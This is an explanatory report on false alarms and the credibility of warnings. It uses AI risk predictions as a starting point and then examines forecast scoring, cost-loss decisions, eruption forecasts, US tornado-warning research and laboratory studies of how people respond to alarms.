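# False alarms, revised risk levels and the credibility of AI risk warnings

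## When a warning counts as a false alarm

A false alarm is a warning whose period ends without the event it warned of. Weather services and volcano observatories count their false alarms, partly because they fear that people who have taken shelter several times for nothing won't do so the next time. People who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) now have the same worry, and their critics say they have already raised false alarms. Whether a particular warning was a false alarm depends as much on its wording as on what happened afterwards.

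In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outdo them within five years, though The New Republic also quotes him as saying "It might be 10 years". Ten years have now passed. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10%, an economist told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, and employers cannot find enough of them. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he has since said he meant image analysis only, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Whether AI now reads scans better than radiologists is still arguable, but as a warning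 about the profession, Hinton's prediction was a false alarm. Such predictions also affected people's careers. The New Republic's writer, a young doctor, knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of them.

### The four outcomes

Forecasters sort every occasion into one of four boxes, which Newcastle University's *Contingency Table* lays out for flood warnings. A warning followed by the event is a hit, and a warning followed by nothing is a false alarm. An event that nobody warned of is a miss. The remaining box, no warning and no event, holds the correct silences. Here is an invented record of 1,000 days:

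| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 8 hits | 32 false alarms | 40 |
| No warning | 2 misses | 958 correct silences | 960 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that were not followed by an event. The Japan Meteorological Agency, among others, uses it to grade forecasts. The detection rate is the share of events that had a warning.

False alarm ratio = false alarms ÷ (hits + false alarms) = 32 ÷ 40 = 80%

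Detection rate = hits ÷ (hits + misses) = 8 ÷ 10 = 80%

A forecaster who warns on weaker evidence will usually catch more events but also raise more false alarms. Florida State University's *Forecast Verification* points out that plain accuracy doesn't help with this trade-off when events are rare. The forecaster in the table was right on 966 days out of 1,000, but one who never warned would have been right on 990 and missed all ten events.

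The term "false alarm rate" has two meanings. The Developmental Testbed Center's *Verification Statistics for Binary Categorical Forecasts* uses it for false alarms as a share of all the occasions without an event, which here is 32 ÷ 990, or about 3%. Other writers use it for the false alarm ratio, which here is 80%. Anyone quoting a "false alarm rate" should therefore say what they divided by.

### Why AI warnings are hard to score

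Placing a warning in one of the four boxes requires knowing when its period ended and what would have counted as the event. Elon Musk gave a time limit in November 2014, when he wrote in an online comment that the risk of "something seriously dangerous" lay within five years, "10 years at most". He added that he was not crying wolf, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*. The period ended in November 2024, but it is unclear what "seriously dangerous" excludes, so a critic can count the comment as a false alarm, while a sympathiser can cite some harm from those years and count the comment as a hit.

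Other warnings name no period. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a single sentence, reproduced by Undark, in which hundreds of researchers and executives ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The sentence gives no date or probability. It is an open warning, meaning one whose period has not ended or that never had one, and no amount of uneventful time can turn it into a false alarm. Critics such as Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the people who accuse them of endangering the world offer no standard argument to reply to. The complaint is fair at least where credit is concerned, because nobody can build a track record on warnings that cannot fail, and readers have to judge such warnings on their reasoning alone.

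Some warnings are about things that probably will not happen. In October 2024, Musk said that AI would most likely be "great", with a 10% to 20% chance that it "goes bad" (Fortune, 2024). If all goes well, the outcome will be the one he called most likely. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* describes villagers who hear "5% chance of a wolf", find no wolf, and decide that the boy's probabilities are wrong, though the missing wolf is almost no evidence of that. Even if twenty independent 5% warnings all give the correct probability, there is a 36% chance (0.95^20) that none of them comes true.

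AI warnings are also hard to judge because precautions often affect whether the harm happens at all. Volcanologists rarely have this problem, since an evacuation saves people but cannot stop the eruption, and everyone can see afterwards whether the warning was right. If an AI developer holds a model back, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019, or repairs a flaw before anyone exploits it, the warning may be the reason no harm occurs. In the table, such an averted event looks the same as a false alarm. Warnings about the Year 2000 computer bug are hard to judge for the same reason, because programmers fixed the bug. But anyone whose prediction fails can claim that the harm would have happened without the warning, so the claim needs independent evidence, such as unrepaired systems that did break.

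Deliberate exaggeration is a separate matter because it depends on what the warner believed, whether or not the warning comes true. The boy in the fable lied, but an honest warning can also prove false. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) describes a "corporate alarmism" in which talk of catastrophe can serve established AI companies, for example by building support for licensing rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. This may well be true, and it would give a company a motive to exaggerate and others a reason to check its claims. But showing that a company deliberately exaggerated would take evidence that its staff privately thought the danger was smaller than they said in public.

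### When acting on a warning is worthwhile

How many false alarms are too many? Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, answer with a standard piece of decision theory from meteorology. Let C be the cost of taking precautions, L the loss if the event strikes people who took none, and p the probability of the event. Precautions cost C whether or not the wolf comes. Doing nothing costs L with probability p, so on average it costs p × L. Acting is therefore the cheaper course when

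p × L > C, that is, when p > C ÷ L.

One worked example assigns dollar values to the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Responding to a shout costs six villagers an hour's work each, or $60 at $10 an hour, and the three sheep at risk are worth $600, at $200 each. Since the response costs a tenth of what the sheep are worth, the boy should shout whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely. If he always shouts at exactly 10% and judges the likelihood well, nine in ten of his shouts will be false alarms, whereas the villagers in the fable lost patience after two.

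Katja Grace, on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, applies the same reasoning to AI. If the loss is 100 times the cost of precaution, C ÷ L is 1%. A village that responds to 100 warnings, 99 of them false, then breaks even, because the total cost of 100 × C equals the loss it avoids the one time the wolf is real. With fewer false alarms per real wolf, the village is better off responding. Grace objects to the custom of treating a single unfulfilled warning as an embarrassment, which she thinks frightens people out of mentioning real risks. To avoid excusing alarmists indefinitely, she suggests collecting their predictions and scoring them.

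The arithmetic is right, but it rests on some generous assumptions. One is that precautions work completely. If they prevent only half the loss, the threshold doubles to 2% and the break-even point falls to 49 false alarms. Another is that the people who take the precautions are the ones who would suffer the loss. A neighbour with fewer sheep at stake, whose cost-to-loss ratio is one to ten, should stop coming after far fewer false alarms than the shepherd would like. The rule also becomes less useful as the loss grows. Anyone who sets L at a million times C can justify acting on a one-in-a-million danger, but nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented event that precisely.

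### What false alarms may do to later warnings

The basic rule's largest omission is the effect of earlier warnings on later ones. If false alarms make people less likely to respond, each one does more harm than the wasted precaution, because it also weakens the next warning. AI researchers have worried about this cry-wolf effect for some time. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, feared that too many unreasonable alarms would make the whole subject of extinction risk look inflammatory. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that when the triggers in AI companies' safety policies produce false positives, they reduce credibility and create pressure to relax the standards, while false negatives let harm build up unseen.

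Roulston and Smith include the effect in their model by letting compliance, the share of people who take the protective action, fall as the forecaster warns at lower levels of confidence. In the simplest version, compliance equals the warning threshold, so if the forecaster warns at 60% confidence, 60% of the public responds. When precautions are cheap relative to the loss, the best threshold is then about 58%, far above the cost-loss ratio and close to the 60% that the UK's Met Office was using for its early warnings of severe weather. In a more flexible version, where precautions cost a hundredth of the loss, a public moderately impatient with false alarms raises the best threshold from 1% to around 30%, and waiting for that level cuts expected costs by more than half.

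The case for keeping quiet until one is fairly sure looks strong only if confident forecasts are reasonably common. Where they are rare and the public is very impatient, raising the threshold saves less than 5%, because people respond only to near-certain forecasts, which hardly ever occur. Warnings of AI catastrophe look much more like this second situation. The compliance curve is also an assumption, which Roulston and Smith describe as poorly understood. They prefer that forecasters publish the probability and let users set their own thresholds.

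*Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, which found that people were reluctant to warn about unlikely but large risks because they expected to be blamed if nothing happened. In one experiment, willingness to warn was 4.56 on a seven-point scale when participants would be named and 5.25 when they would be anonymous. When people stay silent about a risk that turns out to be real, the miss is rarely counted against them.

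### A worked case: eruption forecasts

*Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) attempts to price both kinds of error in volcanology. It applies a machine-learning model, which uses seismic data to score the likelihood of an eruption in the next 48 hours, to past records from five volcanoes. It then compares the cost of acting on the model's alarms with the cost of never acting.

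Their starkest case is Mount Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014. They estimate that closing the mountain costs about $1 million a day and that a missed eruption costs $400 million. Over the test period, the model would have raised 40 false alarms and caught the one eruption. By the measures above, that is a detection rate of 100% and a false alarm ratio of 98%. Following the model would still have saved 90%, because the unnecessary closures would have cost $40 million and missing the eruption would have cost $400 million. At Whakaari in New Zealand, where an eruption in 2019 killed 22 people, the saving would have been 36%.

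These results were calculated in hindsight, and the Ontake figure rests on a single eruption. The model's alarm threshold there, 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, is a cut-off on a score and does not mean an 80% chance of eruption. A more important limitation here is that the calculation assumes every alarm leads to action. Ardid and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that later versions include a level of trust that drops after false alarms and recovers after correct ones. Their numbers allow a rough estimate of how much distrust would eliminate the saving. If 40 unnecessary closures had left only half the hikers obeying the next one, the saving would have been $200 million less the $40 million in closures, still 40% of the loss. Compliance would have had to fall to 10% before the saving disappeared.

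A false alarm does not always ruin a reputation. In 1976 the authorities evacuated the area around La Soufrière in Guadeloupe, and the feared eruption never came. Later assessments judged the evacuation justified, whereas the failures to warn at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia in 1985, and at Ontake and Whakaari, drew lasting criticism. People who lose money because of precautions may be less forgiving of false alarms. At Whakaari, closures cost tour operators income, while visitors bear much of the risk of a missed eruption.

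### Cry-wolf effect, alert fatigue and changed estimates

People may also stop responding because there are so many warnings. This alert fatigue can set in even if every warning is correct. Better forecasts reduce false alarms, but they don't help someone who receives thirty accurate alerts a week. Ardid and colleagues limit the number of alerts by keeping an alarm on until the score has stayed low for several days, instead of switching it on and off. At Whakaari this left warnings in force on 118 of 1,645 days.

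Officials have often assumed both effects without measuring either. Bushfire CRC's *Crying Wolf* reports that by 2010 the US National Weather Service was trying to reduce its false alarms because it expected them to make people complacent, and "warning fatigue" had become conventional wisdom. Tests on actual tornado warnings have since given conflicting results. Mackie (2023), in a briefing note for University College London's Warning Research Centre, distinguishes a single false alarm from a series of them, and reports that the public usually still responds to the next warning if it understands why the last one was false.

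Such explanations must distinguish a change in the danger from a change in the estimate of it. A volcano becomes more dangerous when magma rises, but an observatory may also raise its alert because it has installed a better model, even if nothing under the volcano has moved. In the eruption study, two models using the same seismic record at Whakaari performed best at quite different thresholds, 0.89 and 0.62, so replacing one with the other could by itself start or end an alert. AI warnings also change for both reasons. A company may raise its stated risk because it has trained a stronger model, or because a new test has revealed an ability that the old model already had. Hinton's 2025 revision was a change of estimate, in which he moved the date and narrowed the claim. Readers who see only that a warning has gone up or down cannot tell whether the danger or the estimate has changed.

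## Tornado warnings in the United States

Tornado warnings are a good way to test for a cry-wolf effect, because they are common, most are false alarms, and a government agency checks the accuracy of every one. The US National Weather Service recorded about 1,400 tornadoes a year between 2008 and 2022. People in states such as Oklahoma and Alabama have lived with false alarms for years, but researchers disagree about whether this has taught them to ignore warnings.

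### How a warning is issued and scored

The National Weather Service's Storm Prediction Center issues a tornado watch for a large area when conditions favour tornadoes. One of 122 local offices issues a warning, which is more urgent, when a tornado looks imminent or is already on the ground. Forecasters rely on radar, reports from the ground, their knowledge of how storms develop and "gut or instinct", according to *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015). A warning applies to a specific area and period and includes an instruction to take shelter, but no probability. Warnings covered whole counties until October 2007. Since then, forecasters have drawn a smaller area around the storm's likely track.

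A warning counts as a false alarm even if a tornado formed just outside the warned area or soon after the warning expired, or if it crossed empty country and left nothing to confirm it. By this strict standard, 74% of tornado warnings between January 2009 and January 2014 were false alarms.

The false alarm ratio is so high mainly because radar shows rotation inside a storm much better than it shows a tornado near the ground, and most suspicious storms never produce one. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, assume for their calculations that one in ten storms for which a forecaster considers a warning produces a tornado. At that rate, 10 of 100 such storms produce tornadoes and 90 don't. A forecaster who warns on 6 of the 10 and 18 of the 90 judges four-fifths of the storms without tornadoes correctly, but 18 of the 24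 warnings, or 75%, are false alarms.

The ratio has since fallen a little. The Service's goal is 71% or less, and it met that goal in 9 of 12 years since 2011, according to *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025), an evaluation for the Commerce Department's inspector general. *The Visual Language of Tornado Warnings* (Fields, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Oklahoma, puts the ratio at about 70%.

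That improvement meant that forecasters missed more tornadoes. In May 2011 a tornado killed more than 160 people in Joplin, Missouri, and official reviews afterwards called for fewer false alarms. Brooks and Correia examined 31 years of warnings and found an abrupt change in 2012. The share of tornadoes with a warning before touchdown fell from 70% in 2011 to 47% in 2014, and was 50% in 2016. Forecasters were demanding more evidence before they warned, though they had not become worse at telling dangerous storms from harmless ones. They were also issuing shorter warnings, typically for 30 minutes instead of 45. Warnings for severe thunderstorms, where nobody had pressed for fewer false alarms, showed little or no change in 2012.

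The Service also changed how it measures lead time. Its public dashboard still describes lead time as the time between the warning and the tornado, but since the 2008 fiscal year the published figure has been an average over every minute of the tornado's life. A warning issued after touchdown can therefore have a positive lead time. Bewley and colleagues give the example of a tornado near Dallas in December 2022, which had an official lead time of 2.65 minutes even though the warning came seven minutes after touchdown. Across all tornadoes since 2017, the average lead time is 12% longer under the newer method than under the one described to the public.

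### Deaths and trust

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, tested for a cry-wolf effect by comparing casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, other things being equal. The effect held under several definitions of the local area and of the period over which they counted false alarms. They estimate that the fall in the national ratio over those years reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

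These effects are large, and they concern the outcome that matters most. But casualty records do not show how people responded to warnings, so Simmons and Sutter had to infer that more false alarms led to more deaths by making people less likely to take shelter.

In their earlier work, they found that lead times of up to about 15 minutes reduced casualties, while longer ones were associated with more deaths than no warning at all (reported in Black and Ashley, 2011). One possible explanation is that people who have waited 15 minutes without seeing a tornado decide that the warning was false, even though it is still in effect.

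*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) examined how perceived warning errors relate to trust and response, which casualty records don't show. A large regional survey asked people how accurate they thought their warnings were, how much they trusted the Weather Service, and what they would do in response to a hypothetical warning. People who thought the system made many errors trusted the Service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to choose protective action. These errors included missed tornadoes as well as false alarms, so warning less often may not restore trust if more tornadoes are missed. People's impressions of accuracy partly reflected the errors recorded in official archives, along with their knowledge and demographic characteristics.

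### What people did after real warnings

Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues telephoned households in counties that had just had a tornado or a warning and asked how people had actually behaved. They finished calling within a month of each event, so that memories were fresh. They completed 804 interviews after 17 events and compared the answers with each county's false alarm ratio, averaged over three years.

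People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves. For each extra percentage point in the ratio, the odds of acting were about 2% lower (coefficient −0.020), and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were nearly 5% lower (−0.049). Trainor and colleagues called this the first direct quantitative evidence linking false alarms to protective behaviour, but urged "significant caution" in interpreting it.

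Only 11% of the sampled numbers yielded an interview, and the landline sample had too many women, white people and people over 65. A more serious problem is that everyone in a county was assigned the same false alarm ratio, so the 804 interviews cover at most 17 different values. Other differences among the counties, such as those between the Bronx and rural Oklahoma, could produce the same pattern.

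The county's false alarm ratio predicted whether people took action, but not how common they thought false alarms were. When asked to rate the frequency of false alarms in their area from 1 ("never") to 10, 64.8% of respondents answered 1 or 2, although most of the counties had a ratio above 50%. These ratings did not predict whether people took action. It is unclear how false alarms could put people off sheltering if they hardly noticed them.

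Part of the explanation may be that the survey asked how frequent false alarms were, while the official ratio measures what share of warnings were false. A county with two warnings a year, both false, has a ratio of 100%, but its residents can truthfully say that false alarms are rare. The timing of the calls probably mattered too, because 14 of the 17 events involved a confirmed tornado, and a warning system looks better just after it has been needed. The Service also has no procedure for telling people that a warning proved false, or why, so someone who shelters until the rain stops may never learn whether a tornado touched down ten miles away.

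People also mean different things by the term. Trainor and colleagues asked respondents to say in their own words what a false alarm is:

| Meaning given | Share |
|---|---|
| A justified warning of something that did not materialise | 41.1% |
| An unjustified warning | 35.2% |
| Did not know | 8.5% |
| A test or malfunction, such as a siren going off by accident | 6.8% |
| Nothing happened, with no further explanation | 6.1% |
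| There is no such thing | 2.3% |

The largest group of respondents defined a false alarm as the Weather Service does, as an honest forecast that did not come true. Over a third meant a warning that nobody should have given, whether because of a spotter's mistake or a deliberate falsehood ("they lied to us"). Someone using this second definition could experience ten unfulfilled warnings, consider each one reasonable, and report no false alarms. However, people's definitions did not predict whether they took action, so the definitions help to explain the low ratings more than the behaviour.

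That leaves two possible explanations for the main result. People may learn from experience without keeping count. Someone who has heard many sirens and seen no tornado may look out of the window before going downstairs, without ever thinking of this as distrust. Alternatively, the ratio may be a proxy for some other difference between the counties. The interviews cannot show which explanation is right.

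### A null result in the Southeast

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, did not find the same effect in the Southeast, where tornadoes kill the most Americans. They ran four online surveys in the summer of 2016 with 4,162 residents of 12 southeastern states, about a quarter of whom lived in mobile homes. They matched each person to their county's tornado warning record over the previous five years.

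The average county false alarm ratio was 87% to 88%. On a scale from 0 to 100, residents rated the frequency of false alarms at 39 on average, and their answers did not correlate with their county's actual ratio. The actual ratio did not predict whether people said they had taken action after a warning. The number of warnings the county had received did not predict this either, so there was no sign of alert fatigue.

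Lim and colleagues also found that people who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, as were people who thought warnings were accurate. They call the result for false alarms counterintuitive but don't explain it. Perhaps people who follow the weather closely both notice more false alarms and take more precautions. In 2017, by contrast, Jauernic and van den Broeke found that Nebraska undergraduates who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter.

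After a false alarm, 57.9% of respondents said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions. But 55% said they would look for more information before deciding whether to act, and 38.3% said they would second-guess the warning. Some respondents gave more than one of these answers. Looking for more information can be harmful, because the average warning leaves only about ten minutes to act. People mostly reported relief and gratitude about false alarms, which did not make them angrier than warnings did.

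### Why the studies disagree

A small sample alone does not explain why the telephone interviews and the southeastern surveys differ. When the results are put on a common scale, a 10-point rise in the false alarm ratio multiplies the odds of acting by 0.82 in the telephone interviews (95% confidence interval roughly 0.71 to 0.94), and by 1.06 (0.97 to 1.15) and 1.03 (0.94 to 1.13) in the southeastern surveys. The intervals barely touch, but the one for the telephone interviews is probably too narrow because it seems to treat 804 people in 17 counties as 804 independent tests.

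Geography may account for much of the rest. Lim and colleagues controlled for the state people lived in, so they were in effect comparing counties within Alabama or within Georgia. Trainor and colleagues compared counties across the country with no control for region. If people in some regions both receive more false alarms and shelter less for unrelated reasons, the national comparison will show an effect that comparisons within states won't. The casualty study may have the same problem. The Southeast has very high false alarm ratios and many mobile homes, which offer little protection. Simmons and Sutter controlled for other factors, but a regression can control only for measured factors.

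There are also reasons to distrust the null result. The southeastern counties averaged fewer than 13 warnings in five years, so a single extra tornado could move a county's false alarm ratio by about 8 points. Random variation that large tends to hide a real effect. Nearly all the ratios were also high, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. People may not notice the difference between 85% and 95%, even if they would notice a drop to 40%.

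The studies also measured different outcomes. In *Measuring Tornado Warning Reception, Comprehension, and Response in the United States*, Ripberger, Krocak and colleagues (2019) reviewed earlier surveys and found that between 75% and 90% of people say they will act on the next warning. The share who say they acted after a real warning is lower and varies much more. It was 58%, 79% and 43% for three warnings in Oklahoma City. A survey of intentions, like the 2015 study of trust, is therefore better evidence of how people regard the Weather Service than of how many will take shelter. Lim and colleagues asked about behaviour, but some of their respondents were recalling events from long ago.

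Research on hurricanes mostly supports the sceptics. Trainor and colleagues cite several studies, including Dow and Cutter's 1998 work on repeated evacuation orders, in which earlier false alarms had no significant effect on decisions to leave. The comparison with tornadoes is imperfect because people can watch a hurricane on television for days and see it turn away, so they know why the order was unnecessary, while a tornado warning usually just expires.

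On this evidence, a cry-wolf effect for tornadoes is plausible but unproven. If it exists, it is only one of several influences on whether people act. Even in the interviews where the effect appeared, having no family emergency plan lowered the odds of acting by the same amount as a 38-point rise in the false alarm ratio would.

### Trading false alarms for detection

If the false-alarm effect is as large as Trainor and colleagues estimated, should forecasters issue fewer warnings? Suppose, using invented figures, that forecasters issue warnings for 60% of tornadoes and that half the people who receive a warning act on it. A given household would then receive a warning and act on it in 30% of tornadoes (0.60 × 0.50).

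If the forecasters lower their threshold and the false alarm ratio rises by 10 points, a coefficient of −0.020 implies that the odds of acting change by a factor of e^(−0.020 × 10), or about 0.82. Even odds become 0.82 to 1, so the share of people acting falls from 50% to 45%. If detection rises to 70%, the share of households protected is 0.70 × 0.45, or 31.5%, which is higher than before despite the cry-wolf effect. Detection has to rise by about 7 points to offset the drop in response.

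The result depends on the coefficient. If only sheltering counts as protection, and everyone either shelters or does nothing, the appropriate coefficient is −0.049, and the share acting falls to 38%. The result also depends on how much detection improves with the extra false alarms. Brooks and Correia calculate that when the false alarm ratio is near 75%, detection changes about twice as much as the ratio does, which is roughly what happened after 2011, when both fell. If that held for the whole 10-point rise in the false alarm ratio, detection would rise to 80%.

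| False alarm ratio | Detection rate | Share acting when warned | Warned and acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| 10 points higher, any action counts | 70% | 45% | 31.5% |
| 10 points higher, any action counts | 80% | 45% | 36% |
| 10 points higher, only sheltering counts | 70% | 38% | 26.6% |
| 10 points higher, only sheltering counts | 80% | 38% | 30.4% |

Warning more often produces a net gain when action of any kind is counted. For sheltering, the action that saves lives when a house is destroyed, the result ranges from a loss to roughly no change. Because the coefficient is uncertain, the 95% interval for the product in the second row runs from about 29% to 34%, which includes the starting value.

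The table also treats all tornadoes as equal, which makes the lower threshold look better than it is. Forecasters already warn of most violent tornadoes, so the additional ones they catch are mostly weak. When detection fell after 2011, the loss was concentrated among tornadoes in the two lowest damage categories. A decline in compliance, however, affects the response to every tornado, including the few that cause most of the deaths. A ten-point gain in detection may therefore save fewer lives than the table suggests. Simmons and Sutter, who counted casualties, found that false alarms and lead time had effects of about equal size. They concluded that the Service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by doing the reverse.

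Experts have drawn opposite advice from this evidence. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, Simmons saw merit in reducing false alarms despite the obvious risks. Lim and colleagues tell forecasters who are unsure to issue the warning. Based on the table's numbers, Lim and colleagues' advice looks slightly better, but not by enough to justify warning on every suspicious storm, because the table leaves out the time people spend sheltering.

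Missed tornadoes also draw complaints. In October 2026 a severe weather outbreak in the Southwest led meteorologists to publicly criticise the Weather Service. *Southwest severe weather outbreak raises concerns about NWS warnings* (Gerard, 2026) describes posts about a storm near San Mateo, New Mexico, that had no warning even though its radar image showed flying debris, a sign of a tornado on the ground.

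### Warnings that show a probability

A warning with a single boundary applies the same threshold to everyone inside it. Roulston and Smith's alternative is to publish the probability and let people choose their own threshold. Forecasters and social scientists have been testing a version of this for tornadoes, using displays in which darker colours mark the places a tornado is more likely to hit. People shown a plain outline tend to think its centre is the most dangerous place, when the greatest danger is often near the edge closest to the storm. The shaded displays might correct this mistake.

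Studies of probabilistic tornado warnings have had mixed results so far. Fields reviews studies from 2018 to 2024 in which the benefit depended heavily on the displayed probability of a tornado. In a new experiment, 347 participants saw either the traditional format or the probabilistic one three times in a row. They found the probabilistic version more novel and dramatic, and no harder to understand. But averaged over the three exposures, the traditional version led to higher ratings of likelihood and severity and a stronger intention to take protective action.

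That average doesn't necessarily count against the new format. Fields interprets the results as showing that the format raised people's sense of threat where the danger was greatest and lowered it farther away. If people at the edge of a storm's path feel less need to shelter, and the probabilities are right, fewer of them will shelter unnecessarily.

Fields also asked participants how tired they were of the messages. Reported fatigue was low, and those who reported more of it trusted forecasters more. Fields concludes that the data do not support fears of over-warning. The experiment is too short to support that conclusion, because three simulated warnings cannot show how people respond to ten years of real ones.

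A better test would follow the same households through years of hits, misses and false alarms. The Weather Service is in the best position to run one, but Bewley and colleagues found that it has no data on how the public responds to its warnings. They recommended that it assess how its messages affect what people do. Officials had told them that the agency lacked the staff and resources to formally measure the direct impact.

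## Repeated alarms in the laboratory and in wartime Ukraine

In a laboratory, researchers can decide how many alarms will be false, which nobody can do with tornadoes. But most experiments change the number of alarms along with the share that are false, which makes it hard to tell a cry-wolf effect from alert fatigue. The most direct attempt to separate the two effects uses the movements of millions of mobile phones in Ukraine.

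### A road-salting experiment

For *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn asked psychology students at the University of Washington to run a company that salts a town's roads. On each of 60 simulated nights, students saw a forecast low temperature and chose whether to salt. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing exceeded 20%. Students who finished with a good balance earned a few real dollars. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the full results.

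A control group saw only the temperature. Everyone else also saw a computer's advice on whether to salt. Depending on the group, the computer advised salting when the chance of freezing was at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. About half of the students with advice also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage. LeClerc analysed data from 354 students, after excluding 34 who gave wild temperature estimates or salted every night.

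| Threshold for advising salt | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Freezing nights missed (of 18) | Trust (1 to 6) | Agreement with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

The last column compares students who had the advice with the control group, who did not. A score of 1.00 means the advice made no difference to what people did. LeClerc calls the score compliance, but it counts following advice not to salt as well as advice to salt.

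Trust fell slightly as false alarms rose. Between the 20% and 10% thresholds it dropped by 0.3 points on a six-point scale, about a third of a standard deviation, and the advice lost most of its influence. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) quotes LeClerc and Joslyn as saying that false alarms may be "a subtle contributing factor" when people ignore weather warnings.

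The higher false alarm ratio probably did not cause the drop by itself. It rose by only four points, while the number of alarms rose by a quarter, to 56 nights out of 60. A manager learns almost nothing from advice to salt nearly every night. The 11 extra alarms were also for nights when the chance of freezing was below 20% and salting was a waste of money, so students who ignored them were right to. The experiment therefore cannot separate a cry-wolf effect from alert fatigue, or either of them from good judgement.

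False alarms explain the other end of the table less well. Students at the 40% threshold received the fewest alarms and the smallest share of false ones, and they trusted the forecasts slightly more than any other group. Yet the advice did not influence them. LeClerc suspects that misses were the cause, since 11 of the 18 freezing nights came without a warning.

Among students who saw no probabilities, raising the warning threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to trust, agreement or the quality of their decisions, although Roulston and Smith's model had suggested that a forecaster would do better by warning a little less often. Showing the probability helped more. With the threshold at 20%, it raised agreement from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the expected cost of a night from $1,050 to $991. Trust also rose, from 2.42 to 2.83, but that difference could be chance (p = 0.09). The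 control group's choices cost $1,084 a night, and following the advice perfectly would have cost $920, so the advice alone closed about a fifth of that gap and the advice with a probability closed more than half.

Another experiment, *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, used a similar game and also found that flat recommendations to act were more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect than probabilities were. Forecasts that gave both had most of the benefits of each. Explaining how the probabilities had shaped the recommendation, without giving the numbers, helped little.

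Two results from LeClerc's earlier versions of the task are less encouraging. In one version, where nearly 60% of the alarms were false, students abandoned the advice after an average of three nights, which is far too few to measure a false alarm ratio. In another, students who began with a run of inaccurate forecasts did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved.

### Answering some alarms and ignoring others

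Psychologists have studied false alarms in cockpits, factories and hospitals for much longer than in weather forecasting. Designers of safety equipment set alarms to go off at the slightest irregularity because missing an emergency is so harmful. Most alarms are therefore false, and operators learn this. Bliss and colleagues, cited by LeClerc, found that some operators match their response rate to the alarm's reliability, answering about 30% of alarms if 30% are real, while others answer all of them or none.

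Matching is usually a poor strategy. Suppose that 100 alarms sound, 30 of them real, and that the costs are those of the road-salting task. Answering every alarm costs $100,000, and answering none costs $150,000. An operator who answers 30 at random pays $30,000 for precautions and misses 21 real events on average, which cost another $105,000, for a total of $135,000. Matching therefore gives up 70% of the $50,000 that answering every alarm would save. It makes sense only for people who have another way, such as looking out of the window, to tell which alarms are real.

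An operator can also depend on an alarm in two ways. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, distinguish compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is doing nothing when it is silent. A nurse complies with a monitor by running to the bed when it beeps, and relies on it by doing paperwork while it is quiet.

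In theory, false alarms should damage only compliance (responding to alarms), and misses should damage only reliance (trusting the alarm's silence). If a patient monitor often beeps at nothing, a nurse has reason to ignore the beeps, but its silence is still good evidence that the patient is well. After a monitor misses a cardiac arrest, the nurse has reason to keep checking the patient, but none to ignore a beep. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tested this theory with people flying simulated drones in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. Two groups had monitors that were 60% reliable, but one group's monitor erred towards false alerts and the other's towards misses. Where the pilots looked was consistent with the theory.

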